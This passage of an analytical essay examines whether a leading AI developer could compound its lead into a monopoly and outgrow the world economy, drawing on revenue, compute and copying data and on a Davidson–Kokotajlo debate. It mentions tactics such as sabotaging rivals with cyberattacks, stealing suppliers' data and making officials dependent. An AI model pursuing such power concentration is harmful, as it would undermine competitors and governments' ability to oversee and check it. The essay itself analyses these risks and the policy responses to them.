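Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the starting size, t is time in years, and the growth rate at any moment is k times the current size, as in the earlier blow-up model with p = 2. The table uses k = 0.1 and starting sizes of 2 and 1.

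| Year | Larger firm | Its growth rate | Smaller firm | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 25% | 1.1 | 11% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 33% | 1.3 | 13% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 50% | 1.4 | 14% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 100% | 1.7 | 17% | 6.0 |

The smaller firm reaches a size of 2, where the larger one started, in year five. It follows the same path, always five years behind. The delay never changes, but as growth speeds up, the same five years make a bigger and bigger difference in size. (The larger firm's size becomes infinite in year five, so the formula has to fail before then.)

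The same lead in time gives a larger advantage when growth is faster. If AI companies double in size once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as large as its rival; if they double every month, it makes the leader 64 times as large. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so a six-month lead currently gives three to four times the effective compute. In a later discussion of his essay, Davidson guessed that six months could give a millionfold advantage if AI took over software research and progress became extremely fast. A rival might close a fourfold gap by spending more, but could hardly close a millionfold one.

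### How a lead could feed itself

In the company loop, better AI brings in revenue, which buys compute, which makes the AI better still, as You and Bye point out. The earlier worked example shows how this could widen a lead. Suppose the larger developer's better model lets it capture 30 percent of the value it creates, while its rival captures 20 percent. The leader's compute grows 35 percent a year and the rival's 5 percent, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 3.5 in five years. This depends on the extra compute producing a noticeably better model. Otherwise, both companies would capture the same share and the ratio would stay constant.

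Training costs also favour the larger company, because a model costs the same to train whether it serves a thousand customers or a billion. If a competitive model costs $10 billion to train, a developer with $60 billion of revenue spends 17% of it on training, while one with $20 billion spends 50%. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can serve it more cheaply than several. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a finding by the think tank RAND that the market for large general-purpose models has some traits of a natural monopoly.

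User data could have a similar effect. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a market in which customers generate data that improve a developer's AI, which attracts more customers. Several developers can coexist if the data improve the AI only weakly relative to how quickly they go out of date. Past a threshold, the market tips towards monopoly, even if nobody does anything anticompetitive. The paper suggests that the industry is crossing that threshold as developers rely more on human feedback and AI-generated data.

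### What happened to the leaders

OpenAI's recent history is hard to reconcile with a strong data loop. It has around a billion users, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue within about 15 months. The table gives each company's annualised revenue. For the first three dates, OpenAI's figure is the combined total that You and Bye report minus Anthropic's revenue.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's revenue relative to Anthropic's |
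|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | 5.5 |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | 2.3 |
| End of March 2026 | about $25 billion | $30 billion | 0.8 |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | 0.6 |

Epoch AI had expected the crossover in mid-2026, because Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. It came a few months earlier on these figures, but they overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud providers as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, so the true crossover probably came after March. It had almost certainly happened by the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was 70 percent higher than OpenAI's.

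Anthropic did this with less compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer used at the end of 2025, measured in H100 chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind could have had from 1.0 to 2.5 million, but Epoch considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. OpenAI's lead in compute therefore didn't secure it a lead in revenue, partly because it spent much of its compute on users who pay little or nothing.

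No company kept the best model for long either. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. The last three changes were only about one point each, well within the uncertainty of the scores, so the two companies were practically tied.

Reinvestment might be widening the lead of a small group of companies over everyone else without helping any of them pull away from its closest rivals. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, and You and Bye find that every other company devoted to building models earned less than $1 billion a year when last measured. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

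Measures of market concentration can hide this. The standard index adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, gives developers of frontier models a score of about 490, far below the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market. But that score appears to be based on the number of models each company released, so a little-used model counts as much as a widely used one. You and Bye report that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. If the index used shares of that market, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would contribute about 1,450 points.

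### When spare compute runs out

The leading developers have been able to grow together because others were using most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of all working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half.

A developer's room to grow faster than the world's total compute could run out quickly. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their combined share reaches about 40 percent in two and a half years and roughly 80 percent within five. After that, each can grow only as fast as chip production or by taking share from others. Quadrupling every year would then require the whole industry to more than double its spending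 annually, which Epoch thinks would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

A revenue lead would matter more in such a market. Suppose the leader can earn $3 an hour from a chip and its rival only $2. If they compete for the same chips, the rent rises above $2, and the rival has to give up chips or lose money on them. Compute has already moved this way. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic compute that it had built to compete with Anthropic. The deal covers an entire data centre with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

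For now, the supply of compute is growing so fast that a developer's existing stock does little to protect its lead. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier. If the world's compute triples every year, two thirds of the compute running at the end of the year is new, and any developer that can pay for it can catch up.

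### What holds a leader back

A developer that earns less than the leader can still keep up in compute if investors make up the difference. In the worked example, the rival with a 20 percent capture rate could keep pace with the leader if investors added 30 percent of the value of the rival's compute each year. For a company with $20 billion of compute, that is $6 billion.

Investors can also turn against the company that trails. Axios reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because it was spending so heavily on compute, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. By December, according to Forlini, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation. Landymore (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion on the stock market.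 At $41 billion per gigawatt, that would build about 2 gigawatts, roughly the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but OpenAI's $130 billion would build about 3. OpenAI can afford to compete for another year or two, but not indefinitely at its present losses.

Suppliers also influence who gets compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon, which both sell their own models, so part of what it reinvests goes to competitors. A cloud company would also be unwise to depend on a single customer, since that customer could then dictate the price.

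Competition on price limits what a leader can earn from a better model. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15 percent less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 percent less. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in early 2025, but they think the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue.

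### Copying

Inventing a method takes longer than copying it, so rivals can often catch up with less compute. Davidson mentions OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI published a graph showing that o1's performance improved with more computation per answer, and he thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also collect a model's answers and train their own model to imitate them.

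A developer has to sell access to its model to earn the money it reinvests in compute. This makes the model's outputs hard to protect, because any customer could pass them to a competitor.

Rivals have stayed close so far. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI notes that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Its *Open-weight models* gives longer delays of six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

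The performance of Chinese models is probably the best evidence that methods spread. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, yet finds that their models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If compute alone determined quality, the delay should have been much longer. But Chinese companies earn only a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a developer that is only months behind in capability can still earn far less. Language, regulation and customers' distrust may explain some of the revenue gap.

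### Could a country or company outgrow everyone else?

Davidson's essay is mainly about countries. In his formula, the largest economy eventually produces nearly all of the world's output. He considers four objections:

- Countries that trade grow as one bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could take it past half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.
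- No country can make everything it needs. Cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output threefold for a while, but a country whose economy doubled every few months would soon recover.
- Others can copy the leader's technology, and the leader's own companies would profit from selling it to them.
- Outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the rest. Davidson thinks a government or a shared ideology could prevent such a split.

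The only objection he finds fairly convincing is the one about copying. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

In the first of the argument's two steps, a single company gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It might be the first to automate AI research and get far ahead in software for a while. It could then lock in this lead by buying most of the world's compute, since its better models would attract more investors and get more work out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. While the monopoly lasts, the company controls nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

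The company then needs more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and power plants. Davidson puts the world's total at about $400 trillion, so buying $1 trillion a year would never be enough. Instead, the company would have to build factories and robots that make more factories and robots, and overtake everyone else before another developer automates AI research too. Davidson assumes, generously by his own account, that the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to do this. If its capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end of that time.

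The result depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting amount. The table shows how long the company would take to pass $400 trillion if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow.

| Starting capital | Doublings needed | Doubling every month | Every 3 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 10.6 | 11 months | 2.7 years | 10.6 years |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 9 months | 2.2 years | 8.6 years |
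| $10 trillion | 5.3 | 5 months | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |

A developer that starts with ten times the capital needs only about three fewer doublings to reach a given size. A sum of $1 trillion is a lot for one company, since the whole AI industry's annual investment is approaching that amount.

Davidson would bet against a company managing this, because he expects physical capital to double about once a year when AI first becomes able to do all human work, but he finds it "surprisingly plausible". A company would be easier to coordinate than a country, so it would have the advantage of being able to refuse any trade that helped its rivals catch up.

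He later added a note to the essay saying that he had timed the race wrongly. Instead of copying its factories as soon as AI matches people, the company can wait until automated research has produced much better AI, which could design faster-growing factories. In the later discussion, Davidson described a scenario he found more plausible, in which the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double every month at first and then faster. It would pass $400 trillion in six months only if each doubling took about 13 percent less time than the one before. He still thought the company would probably fail.

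### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that a company could outgrow the rest of the world combined through trade. It would sell software, drugs and other profitable products, then use the money to buy raw materials and hire workers to build a robot economy that would soon expand without outside help. Once that economy was large enough, the company would no longer need the money.

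Kokotajlo also doubts that copying would keep up. People take months to buy a product, take it apart and learn to make it. If the leader's AI made progress a hundred times faster than normal, its products would be obsolete before anyone could copy them. Leaks would also become rarer, because the researchers would be AI systems in a data centre instead of people who change jobs and talk to friends.

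Davidson answered that this assumes the rivals have no comparable AI. If they did, copying would speed up along with inventing. He accepted that Chinese AI six months behind might be too slow to help German factories catch up, but he expects software progress to hit limits eventually. After that, the laggard's AI would be about as good as the leader's, and the laggard could still catch up if factories took years to multiply.

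They also disagreed about companies with irreplaceable skills. The Dutch company ASML has a near-total monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the second-best developer. Kokotajlo thought the leading developer could steal ASML's data, buy the company or hire away its suppliers. Davidson doubted that theft would work, since firms like ASML keep their secrets on isolated machines and in people's heads. But he thought a leader that could sabotage its rivals for years would have a massive advantage, because ASML would have no other developer to wait for.

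The events of 2025 and 2026 support Davidson's side only for conditions like today's, in which every developer still depends on outside suppliers and a six-month lead amounts to a factor of three or four. Nobody has observed a period in which such a lead amounted to a factor of a million. The argument therefore depends mostly on how far one developer's automated software research could advance before rivals automated theirs.

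### What would have to go right, and what governments could do

One developer's lead would have to survive several stages to grow without limit.

| Condition | Evidence so far | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| The larger developer grows faster than its rivals | Anthropic overtook the larger OpenAI | Tax user data or require developers to share them |
| Rivals can't copy its models in time | Open-weight models trail by about four months | Fund open models, or leave copying legal |
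| It obtains most of the world's compute | OpenAI, probably the largest user, had 10 to 15 percent | Review large cloud contracts and mergers, or buy compute for public use |
| Its monopoly survives the automation of AI research | No developer has fully automated its research | Break it up, make it sell access to rivals, or prosecute sabotage |
| Its factories double about every month | The number of robots last took six years to double | Withhold permits, land and power, or tax the output |

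The five conditions aren't independent, because a developer with an enormous software lead would find it easier to stay ahead of copiers, obtain compute and design fast-growing factories. The chance that all five hold could therefore be much higher than the product of their separate probabilities, which would be about 8 percent if each were 60 percent. The software lead deserves the most attention because it makes other conditions more likely to hold.

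Intervention is easiest early, while governments can still rely on rival developers for advice, services and tax revenue. Data sharing would also do little once the leader's AI generated its own training data. Davidson expects a monopolist to try to make officials dependent on its services and to warn them that breaking it up would damage the economy. A government could prepare by keeping contracts with several developers.

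Governments could also widen the lead. Export controls on chips slow foreign rivals without reducing the leader's supply. Kokotajlo worries about a national project that pools every American developer's compute to stay ahead of China, with the leading company's AI running on most of it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that fear of antitrust prosecution may keep developers from working together on safety.

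Physical expansion gives governments the most obvious means of control, because factories and data centres need land, power and permission. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Foreign governments would also have authority over factories in their countries. Davidson expects most early robot production to happen outside the United States even if American companies lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Those countries could tax the output and use the money to buy AI and robots, provided the leader was still willing to sell to them.
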